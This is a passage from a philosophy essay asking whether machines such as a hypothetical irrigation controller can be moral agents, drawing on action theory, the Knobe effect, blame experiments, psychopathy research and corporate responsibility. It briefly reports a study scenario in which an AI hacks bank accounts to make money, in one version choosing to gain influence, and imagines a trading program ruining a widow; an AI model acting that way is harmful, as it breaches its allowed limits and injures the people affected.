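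The second argument is meant to succeed even if the first fails. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, recounts the cases that support it. A racist soldier fights in a just war and obeys all its rules, but he kills because he hates the enemy. A sociopathic soldier is unmoved by killing. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that it would be wrong to deploy either man, and that the same objection applies to an autonomous weapon, which can't act for the right reasons because it can't act for reasons at all.

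The racist soldier's reasons are about the people he kills, so the objection to him can't be that his reasons leave them out. The weapon's defect, if it has one, is different. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, say that acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. They also concede that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. Young (2022) develops this point in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, arguing that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to real soldiers, who only probably act for the right ones.

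The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that a useful military robot would have to tell combatants from non-combatants, just as a human soldier must. The racist soldier can do this too, but he lacks the right reason for sparing or shooting the people he has correctly sorted. Skerker and his co-authors object to autonomous weapons on related grounds. They argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to agents who can understand the value of human life, and that machines can't because they have no personal projects and no sense of their own mortality. A weapon might therefore represent its targets in detail but leave out what matters most about them.

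Madock thinks the demand for right reasons focuses on the wrong feature of war. He imagines two countries that settle a conflict by having machines fight each other in an empty zone, where no human suffers. The machines still can't act for the right reasons, so the argument implies that this war is wrong, though Madock thinks it must be permissible. His objection seems hasty, because Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object to machines making life-and-death choices, and machines that shoot only at other machines don't make such choices. They also allow that other considerations can outweigh their objection.

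The dispute about weapons is over whether armies should use certain agents, and an agent can be unfit for war and still be a moral agent. We object to the racist soldier, for example, because he acts on bad reasons, and we could hardly blame him for that if he weren't a moral agent.

### Acting for a client

A machine's job might also give it reasons that concern someone other than itself. Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, note that philosophers usually picture a moral agent as someone who pursues her own interests within limits set by the interests of others. Stockbrokers, lawyers and performers' managers instead pursue their clients' interests, and their own interest is in fulfilling the role. Johnson and Powers think this is a good model for computer agents, which people put to work to get outcomes they want.

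An agent can serve someone's interests without having reasons about them. Version 1 serves the farming company by producing a large harvest, but its model of the valley doesn't include the company. A program that fills in a tax return likewise serves its user, though its states are about sums and thresholds. Other machines may come closer to a human surrogate. If a trading program turns down a profitable trade because its client couldn't afford the potential loss, the client's situation is part of its reason.

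That reason is about someone else, but it may be about the wrong person. Suppose the program sells worthless bonds to a widow because this is good for its client. The sale ruins her, but the program's reason is about the client, and it considers her only as a buyer at a certain price. If a reason about any moral patient were enough, the content view would count this program as a moral agent and would no longer explain what was missing in its treatment of the widow. If the reason had to be about everyone affected, hardly any human would be a moral agent, since most acts affect people the agent never thinks of. This also supports asking what the program *can* take into account, and not only what it considered in one sale.

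A human surrogate, such as a lawyer, may work for a fee, out of loyalty to her client, or because she thinks a lawyer ought to defend whoever hires her. She clearly cares about the client's good only if she acts out of loyalty. The lawyer who works for a fee resembles Kant's shopkeeper, and the one who acts from duty resembles the neighbour who acts because it is right. So we can't tell a surrogate's reasons from her role alone.

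Another question is whether the reasons are the agent's own. Powers later required a moral agent to act from "her own reasons", and a program that only carries out its client's wishes may have none. A human lawyer also serves a client, but she has her own reasons for taking on the client's aims and can refuse if the client asks her to forge a will. Young considers a similar possibility for weapons, that their behaviour might directly express their commanders' reasons for deploying them, though he denies that this would be a good ground for preferring human troops.

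### From moral worth to moral agency

Kant's shopkeeper deserves no moral credit for his fair prices, but he is still a moral agent and would do wrong if he cheated a child. So an act's lack of moral worth is no evidence that its agent isn't a moral agent. This limits how far the literature on moral worth can support Porter's objection to the effects view.

Arpaly's account of blame may seem more useful, because it covers indifference as well as malice. Jeanne says something rude to Joseph and hurts his feelings. If she comes from a place where nobody minds the phrase, the hurt is an accident. If she is venting after a long day, she is blameworthy because the likelihood of hurting him should have stopped her and didn't. If she enjoys hurting people, she is more blameworthy still. One might compare Version 1 to Jeanne in the accidental case and Version 2 to Jeanne when she is venting, and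 say that Version 2 is to blame because the households' loss leaves it unmoved.

But a landslide doesn't respond to the households' loss either, and nobody blames it. Jeanne's indifference counts against her because she is the kind of being that ought to respond to other people's feelings. The dispute is about whether Version 2 is that kind of being, so an account of blame that assumes an answer can't settle it.

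The inference does hold in the other direction. If a machine ever deserves moral praise for something it does, it is a moral agent, just as Huck's helping Jim would be enough to show that Huck is one. Which acts deserve such praise depends on who is right about moral worth. A machine that spared the households because it understood what thirst would do to them, but had no thoughts about right and wrong, might deserve praise on Arpaly's account but couldn't on Sliwa's. On Sliwa's account, a machine could deserve praise for keeping a promise to a household long gone, if it did so because it knew that breaking the promise would be wrong and cared about doing right.

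## Whether a side effect is part of what an agent does

An agent does far more than it has reasons to do, and a harm can be part of its act even if it appears nowhere in its reasons. Porter objects that the harm a machine causes "may be merely side-effects" of its reasons, and the word "merely" can suggest that a side effect isn't really the agent's doing. On that reading, Version 1 of the controller only opened some gates, and the 40 households' loss of water just happened next. Philosophers of action mostly reject this reading.

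### One act under many descriptions

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagines a man working a pump handle. He is moving his arm, pumping water and refilling a house's water supply. Because the water is contaminated, he is also poisoning the people who live there. In her view, an act is intentional under a description if a certain sense of the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it under that description. The question doesn't apply if he can answer "I didn't know I was doing that". So the same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Oedipus intentionally strikes a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally strikes his father.

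The descriptions under which an act is intentional also have an order. The man moves his arm in order to pump, and pumps in order to refill the supply. If he wants the household dead, "poisoning them" comes next, because he refills the supply in order to poison them.

But suppose he knows about the poison and says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this isn't the kind of answer she uses to define intentional action, though she also asks whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so. In *Practical Knowledge and Foreseen Side Effects*, van Miltenburg recounts Sarah Paul's later version of the example, which has two gardeners. One wants to kill the household and the other only wants his wages, but they make the same movements. They are much like Versions 4 and 2 of the controller. If the household dies, the second gardener has poisoned them,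 whatever we say about his intentions.

Davidson argues in "Agency" that a person is the agent of an event if there is some description of what he did under which he did it intentionally. If I empty my cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea when it holds coffee, then spilling the coffee is my act, though I didn't mean to spill coffee. It isn't my act if the coffee spills because you jog my arm. Similarly, a naval officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, is the agent of its sinking. He would not be the agent if a wave had thrown him against the firing button.

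Once someone has done one thing intentionally, we can redescribe it by its consequences, however remote. Davidson calls this the "accordion effect", a name he takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A queen moves her hand, empties a vial into the king's ear and kills him. Killing him is the same act as moving her hand, because once she has moved it, she doesn't have to do anything more for the poison to kill him. By the same reasoning, when Version 1 opens its gates it also dries out a channel and leaves 40 households without water. If it is an agent at all, depriving the households is something it did, just as watering the wheat is.

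A defender of the content view should therefore accept that the harm is something the machine did. This helps the effects view only a little, because Davidson was asking which events are actions, and his rule also covers a dog that knocks down an old man while chasing a ball.

Performing an act also differs from being answerable for it under a particular description. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention* explains that someone who wants to hold a person responsible for breaking a window has to ask whether he knew, or should have known, that "breaking a window" was a true description of what he was doing. Version 1 didn't know that it was leaving people without water. It is harder to say whether it *should* have known, and much of the dispute about negligence below concerns what "should have known" requires.

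### Two bombers

The philosopher Michael Bratman offers a way to tell an intended result from one that an agent only expects. He describes two wartime pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in it, so as to terrify the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the school is next door and that the same children will die. For Bratman, an intended result has three marks, and the children's deaths have them only in Terror Bomber's case:

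1. It sets the agent further problems about means. Terror Bomber has to work out when the school will be full and which bombs will destroy it.
2. It rules out conflicting plans. If he is considering a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school, he has to drop either that idea or his plan to kill the children.
3. The agent keeps track of it and adjusts to it. If the children move to another building, he changes course.

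Strategic Bomber doesn't need to work out how to kill the children. He can order the troop movement, and if the school empties, he will still bomb the plant, perhaps with some relief.

All three marks concern what the agent does when circumstances change, so we can apply them to the controllers. Suppose a charity starts sending water tankers to the valley. The families will now stay, so Version 4 has to find another way to get them off the land. The tankers make no difference to Version 2, because nothing it is trying to do depends on whether the families are thirsty. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) turns a similar idea into a formal definition of intention for machines.

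But the three marks don't distinguish an agent who weighs a side effect from one who knows about it and ignores it, and the content view needs that distinction. In Bratman's story, Strategic Bomber has worried a good deal about the children and decided that destroying the plant is worth their deaths. Another pilot might drop the same bombs on the same plant without giving the school a thought, although he knows it is there. Neither pilot intends the deaths, so none of the marks is present in either case. Yet Strategic Bomber gave the deaths some weight, as Version 3 does with the households' loss, while the other pilot, like Version 2, gave them none.

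Porter's objection therefore holds for side effects that carried no weight with the agent, but not for those that the agent weighed and accepted.

### The doctrine of double effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The good must also be important enough to justify the harm. So Strategic Bomber may be permitted to bomb the plant while Terror Bomber isn't permitted to bomb the school, though both know the children will die and both raids weaken the enemy equally. Bratman, whose own interest was in the psychology, adds in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* that one can accept the distinction between means and side effects without supposing that it matters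 this much morally.

Some philosophers think the doctrine of double effect can't justify the moral distinctions it is used to draw. Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that a pilot who wonders whether he may drop his bombs should look at the plant and the school, not at his own intentions. *What have I done?*, by contrast, defends a version of the doctrine as part of an account of "negative responsibility", roughly responsibility for what we fail to prevent. If terrorists kill their hostages because a government won't pay a ransom, there seems to be a moral difference between the terrorists and the government, and the doctrine helps to explain it.

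The doctrine of double effect doesn't support the content view. Even if side effects count for less than intended harms, it doesn't follow that an agent whose harms are all side effects falls outside morality. The doctrine concerns which acts are permissible, and only a moral agent, unlike a hailstorm, can have or lack permission to do something. Strategic Bomber also still needs a justification for the deaths he foresees, and he doesn't have one if the plant he bombs has little military value.

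We have to decide whether Version 2 is a moral agent before we can use the doctrine, because the doctrine applies only to moral agents. Even if Version 2 is one, it can't defend itself just by pointing out that the dry taps were a side effect. Somebody would also have to show that the harvest justified them.

### Recklessness and negligence

Two roofers are throwing old slates into a yard so that they can finish early. The first knows that people cut through the yard. He is reckless, because he foresees the risk and takes it without a good enough reason. It never occurs to the second that anyone might be below. He is negligent, because he should have foreseen the risk. If either of them hits someone, we blame him, although his reason for throwing the slate had nothing to do with her. *Intention*, in the Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the similar case of a drunk driver who injures or kills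 someone by accident.

The case of the roofers, like that of the thoughtless polluter, counts against applying the content view to each act separately. But it doesn't show that blame is unrelated to what an agent can think about. Suppose a gull lands on the roof and dislodges a slate. The gull gave no more thought to the people in the yard than the second roofer did, but nobody would call it negligent. Nor would we blame a three-year-old who was throwing things off the roof for fun. The second roofer knows what a falling slate can do to someone's head, and he would have looked down first if his own daughter had been playing in the yard. When we say he should have thought of the people below, we are blaming him for not using an ability that he has and the gull lacks.

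The law of negligence is weak evidence that someone can be morally to blame without being able to take care. A civil court will usually compare a careless adult with a person of ordinary prudence, and it may make no allowance for his being slow-witted and doing his best. But the court has to decide who will pay for the damage, and there can be good grounds for making someone pay who isn't morally at fault. Courts also commonly hold young children to a lower standard than adults, so the law does sometimes take ability into account.

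A more troubling objection is that it is unclear in what sense the second roofer could have done better. When he threw the slate, nothing had brought the yard to mind, and he couldn't decide to think of something that hadn't occurred to him. Some philosophers reply that we should trace his fault back to an earlier choice, such as ignoring his safety training. Others conclude that if there was no such choice, he isn't to blame. If the second group is right, pure negligence isn't a counterexample to the content view. If it is wrong, the most natural explanation is that a general ability to attend to others is enough for blame, even if nothing triggered it that day.

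Recklessness doesn't raise this problem, because the first roofer did think of the people below, though it is less clear how that thought affected his decision. He may have weighed the risk and decided that finishing early was worth it, in which case the people in the yard are part of his reason, though he gave them far too little weight. Or the thought may have passed through his mind without affecting anything. Real reckless people probably include both sorts, and we usually blame them without first finding out which sort they are.

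Version 1 of the controller could no more have foreseen the loss than the gull could, so the people who left the inhabitants out of its model of the valley are better candidates for the charge of negligence than it is. Version 2 may seem reckless because it did foresee the loss, but it resembles the first roofer only in part. He knows, as Version 2 does not, that an injury to someone is a reason not to throw the slate, whether or not he lets it stop him.

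### Knobe's chairman

Philosophers also disagree about whether people bring about foreseen side effects *intentionally*. Nobody intends a side effect, but Bratman argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. This departs from the natural view, on which someone who starts a car intentionally must intend to start it. Bratman can therefore say that Strategic Bomber doesn't intend to kill the children and still leave open whether the bomber kills them intentionally.

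Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, took the question to a public park in Manhattan. He gave 78 people a short story about the chairman of a company's board. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. Half the participants read this version. The other half read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", so that the chairman doesn't care about helping the environment but helps it anyway. (*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that tests whether AI systems can stand in for the participants in such experiments, gives the group sizes as 39 and 39.)

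The chairman's attitude to the side effect was the same in both stories. But 82% of those who read about the harm said that he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said that he helped it intentionally.

To check that this wasn't a quirk of how people think about companies, Knobe ran a second experiment with 42 people and a military story. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill and says he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. In one version, the move puts them in the line of fire, and some die. In the other, it takes them out of the line of fire and saves them. This time, 77% said he put the soldiers in danger intentionally, and 30% said he took them out of danger intentionally.

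Participants also rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame or praise the agent deserved. Across the two experiments, blame for the harm averaged 4.8 and praise for the help averaged 1.4. People who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53.

The results changed some philosophers' minds. Alfred Mele had held that it is always wrong to say someone brought about a side effect intentionally, but he gave up that view in response to an early version of the paper. Knobe himself had concluded in 1997, with the psychologist Bertram Malle, that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. He now thought that conclusion was too hasty.

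Two small samples from one park would be weak evidence on their own, but *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the early work, lists more than a dozen papers that reproduced the result with different stories and with people of different cultures and ages, including children.

Researchers agree far less about the explanation. Knobe concluded that moral considerations help determine how people use the word "intentionally". In a reply to Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman, he notes that they accepted this as a claim about ordinary language, but they doubted that it revealed anything about the underlying concept. Perhaps people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally because denying it would sound like letting him off. Thomas Nadelhoffer and others argued that people judge the harm intentional because they hold the chairman responsible. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*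 (2017), the psychologists Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo thought that breaking any kind of norm, not just a moral one, would have the same effect.

Knobe and Dean Pettit later proposed that people compare an agent's attitude with the one they expect him to have. We expect people to be reluctant to harm the environment, so a chairman who is merely indifferent is more willing to harm it than he ought to be. We also expect people to be somewhat in favour of helping it, and an indifferent chairman is less in favour than that.

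If this last proposal is right, the effect depends on whether we expect the agent to have some attitude toward the harm. We expect a chairman to be reluctant because he is a person, and people can be reluctant to hurt things. It isn't obvious that anyone does, or should, expect an irrigation system to be reluctant.

The effects view treats harm and benefit alike. That may be correct as a claim about which beings are moral agents, but it doesn't match how people assess what those agents do. Participants gave the chairman very little praise for a benefit he didn't care about, as Arpaly would expect from her treatment of Kant's shopkeeper, but they blamed him heavily for a harm he didn't care about. It seems that an agent can earn blame, but not much praise, without having a reason about those affected.

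### A robot in the potato fields

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people judge a robot in the same way. They recruited 614 Americans online and kept the 513 who passed an attention check and didn't rush. Each participant read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield. As a side effect, the fertiliser pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was either an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions". He either knew about the pollution or didn't. The season was either dry, so that many local people fell ill, or so rainy that nobody did.

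Participants rated on a seven-point scale how wrong the act was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. Only his knowledge had a large effect on either rating. For the employee, the company and the robot, the average wrongness rating was above the midpoint when Jarvis knew about the pollution and below it when he didn't. On a standard measure of effect size, the effect of knowledge was 0.19 for wrongness and 0.22 for blame, while the effect of the type of agent was 0.001 for wrongness and 0.04 for blame.

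People also tended to deny that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water, even when he knew he would. So they judged it wrong for a robot to cause a harm they didn't think it wanted, just as they did for a person. This is what we would expect if they saw the robot as reckless. They were more lenient when Jarvis didn't know, although arguably anyone in charge of a field ought to find out what a new fertiliser does.

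Stuart and Kneer expected participants to resist the idea that a robot really knows anything, so they also asked how far people agreed that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, "was aware" of it, or knew about it, with "knew" in scare quotes. People didn't favour these more cautious phrases for the robot any more than for the employee or the company.

The robot did receive less blame than the others in the stories where people fell ill. When it knowingly polluted the water, it also received less blame if people fell ill than if the rain saved them. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. They favour the explanation that when people are actually harmed, others look for a human being to hold responsible and don't want the robot to draw blame away from that person. This is plausible, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and it fell short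 of significance when the robot didn't know (p = 0.078). It would be wise to wait for a replication before relying on it much.

Unlike Knobe's experiment, this one compares a harmful side effect with a harmless one rather than a helpful one. It therefore can't show whether people would refuse to praise an indifferent robot as they refused to praise the chairman.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story in which the harm is not a side effect. A user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. In their first study, 50 British and American participants gave the AI an average of 78 out of 100 for blame and the user 45. A second study, with about 160 people, varied who chose what:

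| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both, in order to gain influence | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the harmful means itself. Giving it its own goal as well made almost no difference, even though that goal was to gain power. This is relevant to Powers's requirement that a moral agent act from "her own reasons", because participants seem to have cared whether the AI chose how to pursue a goal, but hardly at all whether the goal was its own.

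The hacking is a means, so this AI is closer to Version 4 of the controller than to Version 2. It may not be very close, because it is unclear from the story whether the AI thinks of the account holders as people who will lose their savings or thinks only of balances it can move. We can't tell from the study whether this difference would affect anyone's judgement.

Carro and Lagnado also had the human and the AI swap roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. People attributed more of the outcome to the human even when the two had made the same decision or performed the same action. How much people blame a machine seems to depend heavily on the story. In the earlier research that Carro and Lagnado review, people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to make the utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma, but judged humans and AI systems about equally in stories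 about healthcare.

### What people's judgements can show

Knobe warns that people might be mistaken when they call side effects intentional, so ordinary language does not settle whether they are. Stuart and Kneer likewise accept that people may be wrong to blame machines, but argue that the practice could become widespread and so acquire moral and legal significance, because blame is fundamentally social.

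Social practice can create a legal status, but it is less plausible that it can create a moral agent. Courts in medieval France tried pigs for killing children and had some hanged, but treating the pigs as wrongdoers didn't make them capable of wrongdoing.

We can learn from these experiments how the ordinary concept of blame works. Knobe's participants blamed a man for a harm that was neither his goal nor his means, and that he said he didn't care about. A philosopher who insisted that blame requires the agent's reasons to be about the victim would be proposing a new concept, and would need to argue for adopting it. The experiments are therefore evidence against applying the content view to each act separately.

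Participants' judgments about the robot in the potato fields aren't evidence that it is a moral agent. In half the stories, Stuart and Kneer told participants that the robot, Jarvis, knew about the pollution, and in every robot story they said it could make its own decisions. They didn't say whether it could care about anyone's drinking water or see illness as a reason to use a different fertiliser, so participants had to fill this in themselves. Stuart and Kneer suggest that some may have imagined a futuristic, human-like machine. If so, those participants were blaming something that has the capacity in dispute.

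A further experiment could separate the possibilities. Some participants would read that the robot usually changes plans that would make people ill, but didn't this time. Others would read that it has never been able to take anyone's health into account. If both groups blamed the robot equally, the ordinary concept would be closer to the effects view than most philosophers suppose. If the second group blamed it much less, people would be treating the robot's indifference as a fault only where it could have done better.

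## What psychopaths and companies show

Philosophers' usual human example of an agent that can't take other people into account is the psychopath. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes a lack of empathy and guilt, superficial charm, dishonesty and poor control of impulses. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports estimates that it affects about 1% to 4.5% of adults in general and 10% to 35% of prisoners. The traits come in degrees, and many studies compare people who have more of them with people who have fewer.

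Most of us think psychopaths can do wrong. If they can, and if they really are unable to respond to moral reasons, then a being can do wrong without that ability, and perhaps Version 2 of the controller can too. The argument therefore depends on how much of that ability psychopaths lack.

### Moral rules and conventional rules

Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, describes a test that psychologists first devised for children. They ask a child whether it would be all right to talk in class, or to pull someone's hair, if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three reliably answer that the talking would be fine and the hair-pulling wouldn't. They treat the rule about talking as conventional, because an authority can suspend it, and the rule about hair-pulling as moral. People are also said to regard breaches of moral rules as more serious, and to explain why they are wrong by mentioning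 the victim.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to 20 offenders in custody, ten of whom were psychopaths. Unlike the other ten, the psychopaths didn't draw the usual distinction, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair attributed this to their lack of empathy. If other people's distress doesn't trouble you, a rule against hitting may seem much like a rule against parking on a double yellow line.

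But Blair's psychopaths tended to say that breaking *any* rule was unacceptable, even if an authority permitted it. This was a strange mistake, because someone who thought all rules were conventional should say that hitting is acceptable once an authority permits it. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release. He may be right, but their answers would also fit someone who thinks all rules are moral.

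In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave a list of acts to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the prisoners that exactly half the acts were wrong regardless of the rules, which removed the incentive to condemn everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he sorted the list. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to infer that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

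That claim is weaker than saying they *can* know it, and Levy thinks the new test was too easy. The prisoners were told how many acts belonged in each group, which was help that Blair's subjects didn't have. They also had to say what normal people would think, and an anthropologist could do that for a society whose morality she rejects. Intelligence explained 54% of the variance in the prisoners' answers, as one would expect if some of them were working out how other people use moral words. But the prisoners with the most marked emotional deficits did somewhat worse.

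Levy, following the philosopher David Shoemaker, points out that the test's criteria can conflict, whichever way psychologists run it. For example, pinching someone hurts, but it is less serious than blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. And a boxer can give someone permission to punch him.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies, with 4,376 participants, that used other measures of moral judgement. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and 0.10 with atypical performance on tests of moral reasoning. It therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in answers to the dilemmas and 1% in performance on the reasoning tests. Even the 3% may not be a deficit, because the unusual answer to a dilemma is the utilitarian one,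 which utilitarians consider correct. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a later study of offenders, found no meaningful link between total psychopathy scores and moral decisions.

### Knowing without caring

Maaike Cima and her colleagues compared psychopathic offenders with other offenders and with healthy people in 2010, and all three groups judged the dilemmas in much the same way. They concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* gives some support to this reading. Its 102 students answered two questions about each dilemma, whether the act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Those with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call it acceptable. (These were students choosing in imagination, so the result bears only loosely on violent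 offenders.)

Knowing and caring may not be so separate. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, asked 222 male offenders how far they supported five kinds of moral concern. Marshall and colleagues report that those with more psychopathic traits cared less about preventing harm and about fairness. Levy adds that psychopaths score normally or nearly normally on respect for authority, loyalty and purity, though at least one other study found lower concern in all five areas. If the usual pattern is right, psychopaths are least responsive to the moral reasons that are most plainly about other people.

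### Which controller a psychopath resembles

Unlike version 1 of the controller, which can't represent a household, psychopaths can represent people. Song and colleagues combined 42 studies, with 7,463 participants, of how well people with psychopathic traits work out what others think, feel and intend. The correlation was -0.126, so people with more of the traits did slightly worse. The corresponding figures for schizophrenia are around 0.5. Among prisoners and psychiatric patients, the correlation was about as small and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

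A psychopath usually knows what his victim is thinking and feeling but gives it little weight, so he resembles Version 2. He can also use what he knows, as Version 4 does, for example by drawing on his understanding of loneliness to cheat widows out of their savings.

Psychopaths aren't exactly like Version 2. *Thinking about Others' Minds* describes a 2018 study in which Drayton and colleagues found that psychopaths can take another person's perspective deliberately, but don't always do so spontaneously as other people do. Drayton's group suggested that this spares them from processing the emotional consequences of their actions. If so, a psychopath may sometimes be as oblivious to his victim as Version 1 is to the households, though unlike Version 1 he could think about her if it were useful to him.

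Version 2 doesn't always ignore the households. Suppose a regulator cuts the farming company's water allocation whenever a village runs dry. Version 2 can represent the village, so once it has learned about the penalty it will spare the households for the sake of the wheat, just as a prisoner may leave a guard alone because he wants parole. Version 1 couldn't respond to the same penalty unless someone translated it into gates and flows. But Version 2 has only gained a reason like that of Kant's shopkeeper, and it still doesn't respond to thirst as a reason in its own right.

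### Kennett and Aaltola on empathy

Philosophers who consider psychopaths defective moral agents disagree about what the defect is. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that it can't be a lack of empathy, because many autistic people also find it hard to imagine what others think and feel, yet are often conscientious and anxious to do right. She concluded that a moral agent must care about acting on reasons, a concern she understands in a broadly Kantian way. On her account, psychopaths don't take reasons seriously enough, including reasons about their own future.

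Elisa Aaltola replied in 2014 that Kennett had treated two kinds of empathy as one. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what someone feels, and affective empathy is the tendency to share some of that feeling. Aaltola holds that autistic people typically have difficulty with cognitive empathy but can still be moved by another person's distress, while psychopaths typically can work out what others feel but have difficulty being moved by it. She therefore takes affective empathy to be the core of moral agency.

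*Feeling, caring, knowing* provides some evidence for Aaltola's description of the two groups. Boys with psychopathic tendencies reported caring less than autistic boys and a comparison group did about how their aggression affected a victim. This counts against the claim that psychopathic and autistic people lack the same thing. It doesn't show that affective empathy is necessary, since someone might care about others out of principle, as a tired nurse does when she feels little for anyone.

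Neither Aaltola nor Kennett would count Version 2 as a moral agent. Aaltola's account also excludes a controller that felt nothing but had real moral concepts and took moral reasons seriously. But Kennett's might include it, and so might Semler's account of moral agency without consciousness.

### Whether a psychopath can intend to harm a person

Levy's argument for excusing psychopaths is close to the content view. He holds that the content of an act depends on what the agent intends and on the known facts that the agent takes to be potentially relevant. By this definition, the households' loss isn't part of the content of Version 2's act, because Version 2 predicts the loss without treating it as relevant.

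Levy then borrows a scale from Arpaly. An act has the most moral content when the agent responds to moral reasons, less when she knows about them and acts regardless, and least when she doesn't register them at all. Levy thinks that when psychopaths hurt people, their acts are near the bottom of the scale. They may know that the victim is in distress and ignore it, but they don't see the distress as a moral reason. He concludes that they deserve much less blame than an ordinary offender who does the same thing.

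To support this, Levy imagines a psychopath who doesn't help hunt down escaped slaves in a society that thinks helping is a moral duty. We wouldn't condemn him for defying morality, because the local rule isn't a genuine moral rule. But breaking a genuine one looks no different to him, so Levy thinks his ignorance excuses him then too.

This is persuasive if blame is a response to defiance. But Levy acknowledges another view, which T. M. Scanlon and Arpaly hold in different forms, that we blame people for the disregard their acts express. On this view, the psychopath himself can see a difference between the two cases, since he ignores a rule in one and a screaming woman in the other.

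Levy's second argument is that some psychopaths have only a weak grasp of what a person is. People have plans that stretch over years, and to understand this one must be able to imagine oneself in the past and the future. Some psychopaths seem bad at that. One prisoner intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, despite having none of the qualifications. Another felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Levy argues that if such psychopaths can't grasp what it is to have a life, the most they can intend is the sort of harm one could do to an animal.

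Being bad at planning probably doesn't make someone unable to recognise other people's plans. A man who robs a widow may have no idea what he'll be doing next year and still know that she was saving for her grandson. Levy accepts that his argument applies less, if at all, to psychopaths who can plan well, and that others may differ in degree. His argument still matters for machines, because a controller could represent the households in detail, and even aim at their departure, without any conception of what they would lose by leaving.

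### A firm that cares only about profit

Companies feel nothing beyond what their members feel. Suppose the farming company's only goal is profit. Its board approves the plan that leaves 40 households without water, because the wheat is worth more than any likely lawsuit would cost.

List and Pettit think that an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

1. The choice is normatively significant, which means that the agent could do something good or bad, or right or wrong.
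2. The agent has the understanding, and access to the evidence, that it needs to make normative judgements about its options.
3. The agent has the control it needs to choose between them.

None of these requirements depends on the company's reasons being about the households. The choice matters morally because of what it does to them, and the company controls what happens by giving orders to its staff. Most of List and Pettit's argument is about the requirement of judgement. They see no reason in principle why a group that can form judgements about costs and rainfall couldn't also form judgements about what is right. Somebody has to put the matter on the agenda, and the group has to settle it by its usual procedure. If the farming company's board could do this but never does, it still has the capacity, so its concentration on profit is no defence.

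A group could also have a constitution that lets it consider only profit. List and Pettit think this would be a serious design fault from society's point of view, and ask why the law should let people incorporate in a way that makes their company unfit to be held responsible. They also think it can make sense to hold a group responsible before it is fully fit to be, just as parents treat teenagers as more responsible than they are in the hope that they will become so.

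Version 2 differs from the company, although both know about the households and pursue something else. Even the most single-minded company consists of people who could supply the concern that its policy leaves out. A surveyor may refuse to sign the plan or take it to a newspaper, and a director who has spent years thinking about margins may remember carrying water as a child. These people also hear the public blame the company, and some of them are bothered by it.

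Unlike the company, Version 2 has no human members. If the company replaced its staff one by one with programs like Version 2, it could keep its name, procedures and share price, but at some point it would lose the ability to be ashamed of itself. A company's moral agency may belong to the group and not to any single member, as List and Pettit believe, but it still seems to depend on abilities that the members have. So being able to hold a profit-seeking company responsible is weak evidence that we could hold a profit-seeking machine responsible.

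### Three things "moral agent" can mean

People who ask whether a psychopath is a moral agent may be asking different questions, and the answers needn't agree. They may mean any of the following:

- a source of acts that are open to moral assessment
- a bearer of moral duties
- a fit target of blame.

The opening definition of a moral agent covers the source and the bearer of duties and leaves blame out.

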